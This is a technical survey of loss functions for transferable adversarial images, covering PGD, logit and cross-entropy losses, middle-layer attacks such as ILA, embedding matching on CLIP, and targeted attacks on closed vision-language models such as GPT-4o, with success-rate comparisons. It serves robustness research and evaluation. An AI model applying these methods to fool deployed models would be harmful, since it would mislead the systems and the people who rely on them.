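# Output, Middle-Layer and Embedding Losses for Transferable Adversarial Images

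## What transfer means and where a loss can be placed

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misreads it. The picture looks almost the same to a person, but a classifier may label a dog as a toaster, or a chatbot that accepts images may describe a sports car that is not there. Researchers make such images mainly to measure how robust models are. The technique can also protect pictures. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists hardening CAPTCHAs, protecting facial privacy and preventing unauthorised AI training among the technique's applications.

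The most direct way to make an adversarial image is to use the model's own weights to calculate how each pixel affects the model's error. Companies that sell access to closed models keep those weights private, but an attacker can make the image on an open model, called the surrogate, and then try it on the closed one. The victim is the model that receives the finished image and whose weights the optimisation never used. Transfer means that an image made only on surrogates succeeds on a victim. Papers also call access to the surrogate "white-box" and access to the victim "black-box".

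*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual definitions of untargeted and targeted attacks. Let f(x) be the label that a classifier assigns to image x, and y the correct label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an image x′ near x that gets any wrong label, so that f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label y′ in advance and looks for a nearby x′ with f(x′) = y′.

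Most of the later work defines "nearby" by requiring that no pixel value change by more than ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. With ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) chose 8 after trying values from 2 to 64 on one victim model. Larger budgets degraded the image, while the targeted effect levelled off.

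### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find the perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

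Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, θ stands for the model's fixed weights, and L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the label y. Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive, negative or zero, α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. This version raises the loss for the correct label, while a targeted attack subtracts the step to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label.

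The table works one step on four invented pixels, with ε = 8 and α = 2.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 64 | 250 | 30 |
| Value before this step | 127 | 60 | 254 | 33 |
| Gradient | +0.03 | −0.40 | +0.001 | −1.7 |
| After adding α · sign | 129 | 58 | 256 | 31 |
| After projection | 128 | 58 | 255 | 31 |

Pixel A has reached the limit of its budget. Pixel C would still be within its budget at 256, but no pixel can exceed 255. Although the gradients of C and D differ in size by a factor of 1,700, both pixels move by two levels before projection. Zhao and colleagues repeat this step 100 times per image, and Shahgir and colleagues use 300 steps in their main comparisons.

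PGD is a reliable optimiser on the model it runs on. Mądry and colleagues ran it on small networks for handwritten digits and tiny photographs, starting from many random points around the same picture. It reached nearly the same loss each time, but at clearly distinct end points. If that holds for larger models, many different perturbations fool a surrogate about equally well, and the surrogate loss doesn't indicate which will also fool a victim. A result from Shahgir and colleagues also suggests that a low loss is useful only if the loss is the right one for transfer. They trained a network to produce perturbations directly, and a version with four times as many parameters reached a lower loss on the surrogates but fooled the victims less often (50.8% against 53.4%).

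### What a loss can measure in a classifier

An image classifier passes the pixels through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations or features, and the last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and toaster become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of one label's probability, which here gives 0.17 for dog and 3.17 for toaster. An attacker with a picture of a dog can use this output loss in an untargeted attack, by trying to raise the 0.17, or in a targeted attack toward "toaster", by trying to lower the 3.17.

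The attacker can also use a feature-level loss, which compares the activations at an earlier layer with a reference. The attack may push them away from the activations of the original picture, or towards those of a picture of a toaster. The layers above the chosen one don't contribute to the gradient, so their peculiarities cannot shape the perturbation. This is one reason to expect the choice of layer to affect transfer. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) plots attack success against layer depth for three surrogate classifiers.

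### CLIP and its embedding space

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. It has no fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how the two encoders were trained together on 400 million images paired with text. Training compares embeddings by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In a batch of N image-text pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. The batch size was 32,768, so each step involved over a billion pairings.

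CLIP can still act as a classifier. A user embeds the name of each class as a short text and picks the text most similar to the image. A softmax over those similarities gives probabilities, so an attacker can use an output loss. An attacker can also skip the class names and apply an embedding-matching loss to the image embedding alone. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) gives an untargeted form, which minimises the similarity between the embeddings of the altered and original images, and a targeted form, which maximises the similarity between the altered image and a caption of the attacker's choice, an image-to-text target. Zhao and colleagues also test an image-to-image target, where they generate an image from the caption with a text-to-image model and match its embedding.

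Many CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, which cut the picture into small squares and carry one vector, called a patch token, for each square through all the layers. An extra vector, the CLS token, passes through the same layers and gathers information about the whole picture. The global embedding comes from the CLS token's final state. An attacker can therefore match one vector for the whole image or several hundred local ones, at the last layer or an earlier one.

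### From encoder to answer in a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text and generates text. The open model LLaVA, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, shows the common design. CLIP's image encoder produces a grid of features Z. The connector, in this first version a single matrix W, converts them into visual tokens H = W · Z, which have the same size as the vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, then processes the visual tokens together with the user's question and generates an answer. *SVIT* (2023) writes the whole chain in one line:

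answer = language model( [connector(encoder(image)), instruction] )

Later versions use different components in the same order. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the connector as a small multi-layer network, and *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B has 24 layers in its encoder and 32 in its language model.

An output loss sits at the end of this chain and is computed from the probability the VLM gives a target answer. The VLM assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of one), and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these. If the three tokens of a target answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the answer has probability 0.01 and its loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. LLaVA's developers also raise the probability of target answers during training, but they do it by changing the weights of the connector and the language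 model, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. A feature-level loss can be placed at any layer in the chain. An embedding-matching loss needs only the vision encoder, so the attacker doesn't have to load the language model.

LLaVA's language model receives the grid of patch features, not the single global embedding, so a loss on the global embedding measures a vector the language model never receives. LLaVA's training also leaves the CLIP encoder frozen, so an adversarial image made on that encoder uses part of the victim's weights and is a weak test of transfer. Huang and colleagues avoided this by excluding their victims' encoders from their surrogates.

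| Loss family | Classifier | CLIP | VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output loss | Class scores or probabilities | Similarities to a list of class names | Probability of a generated text |
| Feature-level loss | Activations of a middle layer | Activations of a middle encoder layer | Activations in the encoder, the connector or the language model |
| Embedding-matching loss | No joint space with text | Image embedding against a picture, a caption or the original | The same, on the vision encoder alone |

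In every cell of this table, the attacker changes only pixels and does not edit middle-layer activations or add the target caption to the victim's prompt. The attacker backpropagates the loss to the image, PGD adjusts the image, and the victim receives only that image. The families differ in where the attacker measures the error, and they can be combined. Shahgir and colleagues, for example, train their generator with a loss from PRAFAttack that adds the similarity of the final global embeddings to the distances between CLS tokens and between patch tokens at middle layers.

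### How papers score success

The simplest measure of transfer between classifiers is the victim's accuracy after the attack. In their 2016 study, Liu and colleagues took 100 images that all five of their classifiers labelled correctly. VGG-16 correctly labelled only 19% of the adversarial versions made on ResNet-152, so 81% transferred. For targeted attacks, they report a matching rate, the share of images that the victim gives the chosen label. Some papers calculate rates over fewer images. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* includes rates that cover only the images that fool the surrogate. If 80 out of 100 images fool the surrogate and 40 of those also fool the victim, such a rate is 50%, although only 40 of the 100 images fooled both.

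A VLM answers in free text, so an evaluation needs a way to decide whether the answer matches the target. Zhao and colleagues embed the answer and the target caption with CLIP text encoders and report the cosine similarity, called the CLIP score. Unaltered images already score between 0.39 and 0.46 on average, depending on the victim model, even though their answers have nothing to do with the target. A score of 0.40 on LLaVA, where unaltered images score 0.388, therefore shows almost no effect, while 0.755 on BLIP, an older captioning model, shows a large one. The score also depends on the text encoder. For the same unaltered images on LLaVA, one CLIP text encoder gives 0.28 and another gives 0.44.

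For untargeted attacks, *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the CLIP similarity between image and text drops below the mean for the original inputs. This criterion is lenient because some of the original inputs already fall below that mean. The paper also averages the success rate over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40. Huang and colleagues instead define the success rate as the relative fall in performance, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 40% counts as 50%.

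Recent work on closed models mostly counts an attack as successful when caption similarity reaches a threshold. The victim model describes the adversarial image and the target image, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Shahgir and colleagues require a score of at least 0.5, while *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) requires at least 0.3. A lower threshold gives a higher success rate.

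Keyword matching is the common cross-check. In *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), people assign three keywords to each target image, and the score is the share of answers that contain at least one, at least two or all three. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) presents this as a check that needs no judge, but that depends on the implementation. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* uses GPT-4o to decide whether the description mentions or implies the keywords.

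An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on how success is measured. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports that its attack, M-Attack, has a 95% success rate on GPT-4o when measured by caption similarity. The rate is 82% when measured by the loosest level of keyword matching, and 13% when every keyword has to match.

Scores from different papers are not comparable, both for this reason and because the budget, test images, surrogates and victims vary. Shahgir and colleagues measured PRAFAttack at 61.6% with a budget of 16 and 22.5% with a budget of 8. With the larger budget, it fell to 43.0% on images from another dataset. M-Attack scores 95% on GPT-4o, but *SGHA-Attack* (2026), using its own criteria, reports that it reaches a targeted success rate of only 23.1% on the open model UniDiffuser. Comparisons between two losses are most informative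 when one team tests both with everything else held fixed.

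## Attacking the classifier's output, 2013–2021

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the first evidence of transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that made a neural network misread a picture of a handwritten digit, then showed the altered pictures to other networks. Some of these networks had a different design, and some had learned from a separate part of the training data. Both kinds of network misread many of the altered pictures.

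Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which made the search require much less computation. FGSM amounts to a single PGD step with α = ε, so every pixel moves by the full budget. They also proposed that transfer happens because neural networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so changes too small to see add up across the picture. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.00001, moving every value by 8 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 12. Models that learned similar weights would then make the same errors.

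Adversarial images also transfer between classifiers that are not neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five copies of each of five kinds of digit classifier, with each copy of a kind trained on a separate set of 10,000 digits. Over 94% of the adversarial images made on one logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, fooled the other copies. For neural networks, the figure was at least 49%. Transfer between different kinds of model was uneven. A support vector machine misread 91% of the images made on logistic regression, but the neural network misread at most 38% of the images from any one source.

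The same team attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. For each service, they sent 800 queries, trained a logistic regression surrogate to imitate the answers, and used the surrogate to make adversarial images. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of these images and Google's misclassified 89%. This method requires querying the victim to build the surrogate, whereas most later work uses ready-made surrogates.

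### Untargeted and targeted transfer

Liu and colleagues moved from digits to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that untargeted attacks transferred far more often than targeted ones. Between 61% and 95% of their untargeted images made on one network also fooled another. To make targeted images, they minimised the cross-entropy of the target label for 100 steps. Each surrogate gave the target label to every image made on it, but no other network gave that label to more than 4% of them.

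The perturbations had an average root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, larger than any perturbation that a limit of ε = 16 allows, and increasing them further did not improve targeted transfer. Attacking four networks at once did improve it, with the fifth network giving the target label to between 11% and 46% of the images, depending on which network was held out. These perturbations were also larger, however, at about 30. Untargeted images made on four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time, with perturbations of about 17.

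The gap also appeared on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. The researchers themselves judged that 76% of the targeted images made on four networks received labels unrelated to the correct one, but only 18% received a label close to the target. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%.

Liu and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation. They found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, which counts against the idea that the networks share one harmful direction, but that the boundaries around the correct label lined up well. They also recorded the labels each network assigned to images on a plane spanned by VGG-16's gradient and one random direction. No network used more than 21 of the 1,000 labels there. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region of the correct label, whose boundary is roughly the same across networks.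 A targeted attack has to reach the target label's region, which may not exist anywhere along the directions it searches.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated that the harmful directions around an image span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two models share a significant part of it. Two networks can therefore share weaker harmful directions even if their steepest directions differ. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed cases in which transfer fails, so transfer is not inevitable between models that learn the same task.

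### Overfitting to the surrogate

Replacing FGSM's one large step with many small ones works very well on the surrogate but can make transfer worse. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, re-tested over a hundred attacks under common settings. The table gives the success rates of four untargeted attacks that all use cross-entropy, with 1,000 images, ε = 16 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ViT is a vision transformer.

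| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum and input diversity | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |

Increasing the number of steps from one to ten doubles success on the surrogate but cuts it by a third or more on the three victims. The perturbation increasingly exploits details of ResNet-50 that the other networks do not share, much as a model can memorise its training data and do badly on new data.

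The last two rows show common remedies. Momentum adds the gradients of earlier steps to the current one, which smooths out directions that appear in only one step. Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image before calculating the gradient, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) combined the two and reached an average success rate of 73.0% against leading defences from a 2017 competition, 6.6 points more than the winning attack. Neither remedy changes the loss, so a paper proposing a new loss needs to show a gain over cross-entropy when both remedies are in use.

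Extra steps can still help up to a point. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that an embedding-matching attack on six closed VLMs had an average success rate of 69.5% at 100 steps, 85.5% at 300 and 84.5% at 500.

### Why cross-entropy weakens in a targeted attack

Targeted attacks have a further problem, which comes from the softmax. Let z_t be the score (also called the logit) of the target class and p_t its probability. The cross-entropy loss is

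L = −ln p_t = −z_t + ln Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all classes. The derivative of the first term with respect to z_t is −1. The derivative of the second is exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j), which is p_t itself. The gradient on the target score is therefore p_t − 1, and it shrinks towards zero as the attack succeeds on the surrogate.

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) removes the softmax and uses the logit loss, L = −z_t. The gradient of this loss with respect to the target score is −1 at every step. The table compares the two losses for an attack towards "toaster", with the dog score fixed at 4 and the cat score at 2.

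| Toaster score | Toaster probability | Gradient of cross-entropy | Gradient of logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.96 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.47 | −0.53 | −1 |
| 8.7 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −1 |
| 13 | 0.9999 | −0.0001 | −1 |

Untargeted attacks avoid this problem. They lower the probability p of the correct label, so p − 1 starts close to zero and falls towards −1 as the attack succeeds.

Zhao, Liu and Larson attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to this vanishing gradient, but that explanation is incomplete because their attacks use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and their momentum rule divides every gradient by its total size. In the example above, cross-entropy raises the toaster score and lowers the other two in the same proportions at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.04. The effect is about 94 times weaker at 0.99, but the sign function discards that difference. The gradient's size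 can still matter if it becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, or if the attack adds up gradients from several surrogates and some are already fooled.

The two losses also differ in direction, since cross-entropy lowers the scores of the other classes while the logit loss acts only on the target score. In one comparison by Zhao, Liu and Larson, the C&W loss, an older loss on raw scores that also lowers competing scores, transferred consistently worse than the plain logit loss. They suggest that lowering the other scores keeps the target score from rising as far as it could.

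### Results of the logit loss

The main experiments in *On Success and Simplicity* use 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a perturbation budget of 16 and a preassigned target label for each image. The attacks differ only in their loss. They all use momentum, input diversity and gradient smoothing that imitates small shifts of the image. The comparison includes cross-entropy, the logit loss and Po+Trip, an earlier and more complicated loss whose gradient grows during the attack. The success rates below are for images made on ResNet-50.

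| Loss | Victim | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | DenseNet-121 | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | DenseNet-121 | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| Cross-entropy | Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Po+Trip | Inception-v3 | 2.9% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Logit | Inception-v3 | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

On DenseNet-121, the three losses perform almost equally at 20 steps, but by 300 steps the logit loss is 30 points ahead of cross-entropy. Earlier work on targeted transfer typically stopped at 20 steps or fewer, a practice carried over from untargeted attacks, which converge quickly. It therefore compared attacks before their results had diverged. More steps are not enough by themselves, though. Of the three additions to plain PGD, only input diversity produced substantial targeted transfer when used alone.

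For some pairings, the choice of surrogate and victim still matters more than the loss. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, the logit loss reached a success rate of only 5.3% after 300 steps, and cross-entropy reached 2.9%.

The two losses can perform about equally well on an easy test. In attacks on an ensemble that included close relatives of the victim, the average success rates after 100 steps were 87.7% for cross-entropy and 88.1% for the logit loss. The results also depend on the target class. Cross-entropy did better, by 89.9% to 83.8%, when the target was the class that the model ranked second for the original image, but the logit loss succeeded more than twice as often, by 52.8% to 25.1%, when the target was the class ranked last out of 1,000.

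The logit loss also kept its advantage in targeted attacks on a commercial system. Zhao, Liu and Larson used images made on four surrogates to attack Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels per image. The target appeared among the labels for 18% of the images with the logit loss, 8% with Po+Trip and 7% with cross-entropy. The logit loss and cross-entropy tied at 51% for untargeted success.

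More elaborate methods did not clearly outperform the logit loss. TTP trains a separate image generator for each target class on additional data. With a budget of 16 and a single ResNet-50, TTP had a success rate of 79.6% on DenseNet-121, compared with 75.9% for the logit loss. With an ensemble of four ResNets, the logit loss reached 99.4% and TTP 92.9%. Halving the budget to 8 widened this gap, with the logit loss at 92.6% and TTP at 63.2%.

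The other elaborate rival, FDA, trains small classifiers on the surrogate's middle layers. Its code had not been released, so the comparison covers only one setting from the FDA work, in which the attack starts from random noise and has no pixel limit. In that setting, the best version of FDA transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 in 65.8% of cases, compared with 69.3% for ordinary cross-entropy and 84.1% for the logit loss. Po+Trip did best on this pair, at 88.1%. Without a pixel limit, the test is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on images that still look unaltered.

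### Later challenges to the logit loss

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) confirms that the logit loss keeps raising the target score and transfers much better than cross-entropy or Po+Trip. It also finds that the scores of other classes rise significantly during long attacks. The paper argues that an attacker should maximise the margin between the target score and the rest, which is nearly the opposite of what Zhao, Liu and Larson concluded from the C&W loss.

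It proposes rescaling the scores before the softmax, and one version keeps cross-entropy as the loss. In the toaster example, dividing scores of 8.7, 4 and 2 by 5 lowers the toaster probability from 0.99 to 0.61. Cross-entropy then still has a useful gradient and continues to lower the other classes' scores. A follow-up by the same group, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), reports that a version with automatic rescaling outperforms the plain logit loss.

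The two findings may be compatible, because the usual C&W loss lowers only the strongest competing class at each step, while cross-entropy acts on all of them. The success of rescaled cross-entropy suggests that plain cross-entropy is weak because the softmax saturates too early, and that attacks using a loss on the final output can transfer well with or without a softmax.

### A fair output-loss baseline

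For untargeted attacks, a fair baseline is cross-entropy with momentum and input diversity. The choice of baseline strongly affects how well the middle-layer attacks FIA and ILA compare. In tests by Wang and colleagues, FIA fooled VGG-16 with 71.2% of its images and ILA with 68.7%, compared with 57.9% for cross-entropy with momentum alone. With input diversity added, cross-entropy reached 71.0%, and on Inception-v3 it led FIA by 57.1% to 40.2%. The comparison with input diversity does not isolate the effect of the loss. A proper test would give both losses the same additions, since input diversity can be added to FIA as well.

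Weak baselines are common even among attacks that share a loss. Wang and colleagues found that several newer ways of processing the gradient did worse than the older VMI-FGSM. One of them, AI-FGTM, fooled Inception-v3 with 33.0% of its images, compared with 57.3% for VMI-FGSM.

For targeted attacks, the baseline should be the logit loss with input diversity, run until transfer levels off, which took about 300 steps in the 2020 experiments. The victims should include architectures unlike the surrogate's, and the targets should not be classes to which the model already assigns high probability. The early feature-level papers on targeted transfer mostly used 20 steps or fewer. For the pair ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, a new attack with a 50% success rate would nearly double the rate of cross-entropy at 20 steps but would still be more than 20 points below the logit loss at 300 steps.

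Later work has largely adopted this standard. Wang and colleagues set 300 steps for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones, and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes the logit loss as transferring better than cross-entropy. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) improves on the attack without changing the loss. It fine-tunes the finished image and averages the results along the way. With a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks as the surrogate, this raised the logit loss's targeted success on Inception-v3 from 26.1% to 34.2%.

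## Moving the loss to a middle layer, 2015–2020

Between 2015 and 2020, several teams moved all or part of the loss from the classifier's output to a middle layer. Some pulled that layer's activations towards those of another image, and others pushed them away from those of the original. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) pushes the activations in a direction that an ordinary output-loss attack has already found.

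### Matching the features of another picture

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, worked with pairs of photographs: a source, which they altered, and a guide, whose activations they wanted to copy. Let F_l(x) be the activations at layer l for image x, and let g be the guide. They searched for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖F_l(x′) − F_l(g)‖²

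while every pixel stays within the budget around the source. The double bars give the length of a vector, so the loss is the squared distance between two sets of activations. It contains no class label.

The loss still changed the label on the surrogate, an early ImageNet classifier called CaffeNet. Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of source and guide images and altered each source, within a budget of 10, to match its guide at the last layer before the class scores. CaffeNet gave none of the altered images the source's label and gave 95% of them the guide's.

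Late layers were much easier to control than early ones. The optimisation cut the distance to the guide to 12% of its starting value at the last layer before the scores, but only to 66% at the second convolutional layer. An untrained CaffeNet with random orthogonal weights also reached 12% at the late layer, so a close match on the surrogate is weak evidence that another network will respond to the same change.

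On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but they usually didn't choose the guide's class. Liu and colleagues found the same gap between untargeted and targeted transfer with output losses. Sabour and colleagues were studying what networks represent, not trying to improve transfer, and they give no transfer rate for an output loss on the same pairs, so we can't tell from the 54% whether the middle layer helped.

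### The Activation Attack

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, turned feature matching into a targeted transfer attack. Their Activation Attack minimises

‖F_l(x′) − F_l(t)‖

where t is a picture of the target class. Dropping the square changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, so the loss is essentially the one from 2015. The attack differs in how it uses the loss. It takes ten steps with momentum, and it picks t from a small library of pictures of the target class, choosing the one whose activations lie furthest from those of the source. Inkawhich and colleagues also ran the attack at many layers to find where transfer was best.

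The table gives their results on ResNet-50 with a budget of about 18. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Every attack in the table is targeted, but the third column counts any wrong label, not only the target.

| Surrogate and data | Attack | Any wrong label | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Output loss with momentum | 84.1% | 42.5% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Activation Attack | 91.5% | 75.1% |
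| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Output loss with momentum | 76.2% | 37.7% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Activation Attack | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Output loss with momentum | 47.8% | 2.3% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Activation Attack | 80.6% | 2.6% |

The middle-layer loss raised targeted success by 18 to 33 percentage points with ten classes. With 1,000 classes, it caused ResNet-50 to misclassify images far more often, but almost never as the chosen label.

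Much of the targeted failure on ImageNet happened on the surrogate, before transfer. ResNet-50 gave the target label to 2.57% of all images, and to 8.63% of the images that had already reached the target on the surrogate. Matching the features of one target picture therefore produced the target label on the surrogate, DenseNet-121, for at most 30% of images (2.57 / 8.63). Ten steps may have been too few, since the logit loss kept improving for 300. Another reason, according to Inkawhich and colleagues, is that no layer of their ImageNet surrogate separated the classes well, so moving towards one picture of a class doesn't necessarily lead into the region of that class. They suggest aiming at the average of many pictures instead.

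The best layer to attack also varied with the model and dataset. DenseNet-121 groups most of its layers into four blocks. According to the layer list that Inkawhich and colleagues published, its best layer was the end of the fourth block on CIFAR-10 and the end of the second on ImageNet. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the best layer was near the middle of the network.

For a given surrogate, however, Inkawhich and colleagues found that success varied with layer depth in the same way whichever victim they tested. An attacker could therefore find a good layer on a stand-in victim and use it against the real one. They looked for a cause but call their evidence inconclusive. The best CIFAR-10 layers separated the classes well, but the layer with the widest separation was not always the best.

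### Pushing features away from the original

An untargeted attack doesn't need a second picture. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (TAP), by Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), increases the distance between the activations of the altered image and those of the original. In outline, it maximises

cross-entropy + λ · Σ D(F_l(x′), F_l(x)) + η · S(x′ − x)

D measures the distance between two sets of activations, and the sum runs over all layers. S rewards smooth perturbations, and λ and η set the weight of the added terms.

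According to Wang and colleagues, the smoothness term applies a fixed filter to the perturbation and rewards a large result. For example, if the filter averages neighbouring pixels, two neighbours that both rise by 8 give an average of 8, while a rise of 8 next to a fall of 8 gives 0 and no reward. The attack therefore favours patches of pixels that all change in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues report that this smoothing helps images transfer. Because TAP combines the smoothness term with a feature distance, its results can't be credited to the feature distance alone.

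Distance alone is a poor objective because it rewards any large change at the chosen layer, even one that doesn't affect the class. *Exploring Transferable and Robust Adversarial Perturbation Generation* (2021) reports that attacks of this kind overfit the surrogate as the number of steps grows. A squared distance also has zero gradient when x′ equals x, because the distance is at its minimum there. The attack therefore needs random noise or another term, such as TAP's cross-entropy, to start.

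### The Intermediate Level Attack

ILA keeps the aim of a large change at a middle layer but also fixes a direction for it. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, describe the following procedure:

1. Run an ordinary attack on the surrogate for a few steps to get an adversarial image x′.
2. Choose a layer l and record how x′ changes its activations: Δ′ = F_l(x′) − F_l(x).
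3. Return to the original image x and start a new adversarial image x″, whose own change at the layer is Δ″ = F_l(x″) − F_l(x).
4. At each step, adjust the pixels to raise the dot product Δ″ · Δ′, and move any pixel that has left its budget back to the limit.

The dot product equals the fixed length of Δ′ times the projection of Δ″ onto Δ′, which is how far the new change reaches in the old direction. The table compares three possible new changes for a layer with only two activations, where the first attack produced the change (2, 0).

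| New change | Length | Dot product with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (3, 2) | 3.6 | 6 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 0 |

A pure distance loss would pick (0, 5), the longest of the three, even though it is perpendicular to the change that fooled the surrogate. A loss that rewarded only direction would pick (2, 0). ILA picks (3, 2), which deviates a little from the original direction but extends further along it than (2, 0) does.

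This trade is only possible at a middle layer. In pixel space, the first attack may already have made the perturbation as large as the budget allows. The change at layer l has no such limit, and two perturbations of the same size in pixel space can produce very different changes there. Huang and colleagues use the first attack's direction as a guide. It transfers far better than random noise, but they see no reason to think it is the best direction.

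They also tested a more flexible loss, which adds the cosine similarity between the two changes to α times the ratio of their lengths. In the example, α = 1 gives scores of 2.0, 2.6 and 2.5, so (3, 2) still scores highest, but α = 3 gives 4.0, 6.2 and 7.5, so (0, 5) does. With the best α for each case, the flexible loss lowered victim accuracy by only about one point more than the dot product did. The best α differed from model to model, so the plain dot product is more practical.

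### How much ILA adds to other attacks

The main CIFAR-10 experiments use a small budget of about 4. Each comparison uses 20 steps in total. The table shows GoogLeNet's accuracy on images made with ResNet18 as the surrogate, so a lower number means a stronger attack. GoogLeNet scores 94.9% on unaltered images. Iterative FGSM is PGD without a random starting point.

| First attack | 20 steps of that attack | 10 steps, then 10 of ILA |
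|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 58.6% | 35.8% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 45.1% | 37.7% |
| TAP | 41.6% | 36.8% |

ILA improves on plain iterative FGSM by 23 points, but on the two stronger attacks by only 7 and 5. The three initial attacks differ by 17 points alone and by 2 points after ILA. The initial attack mainly supplies a direction, and the direction from iterative FGSM, the crudest of the three, is at least as good as the others.

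ILA is much more effective than iterative FGSM on the victim but slightly less effective on the surrogate, ResNet18, whose accuracy is 7.6% after ILA and 3.3% after iterative FGSM.

On ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Inception-v4's accuracy was 21.5% under TAP and 16.3% when ILA replaced TAP halfway through the attack. Huang and colleagues wrote their own version of TAP because its code was unavailable. The test measures what ILA adds to TAP, but doesn't compare the two losses from the same starting point.

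The comparison with input diversity is more informative because the standard output-loss baseline includes input diversity. Inception-v4's accuracy was 50.2% after a cross-entropy attack with input diversity and 26.7% after ILA refined that attack. However, the original attack did not use momentum.

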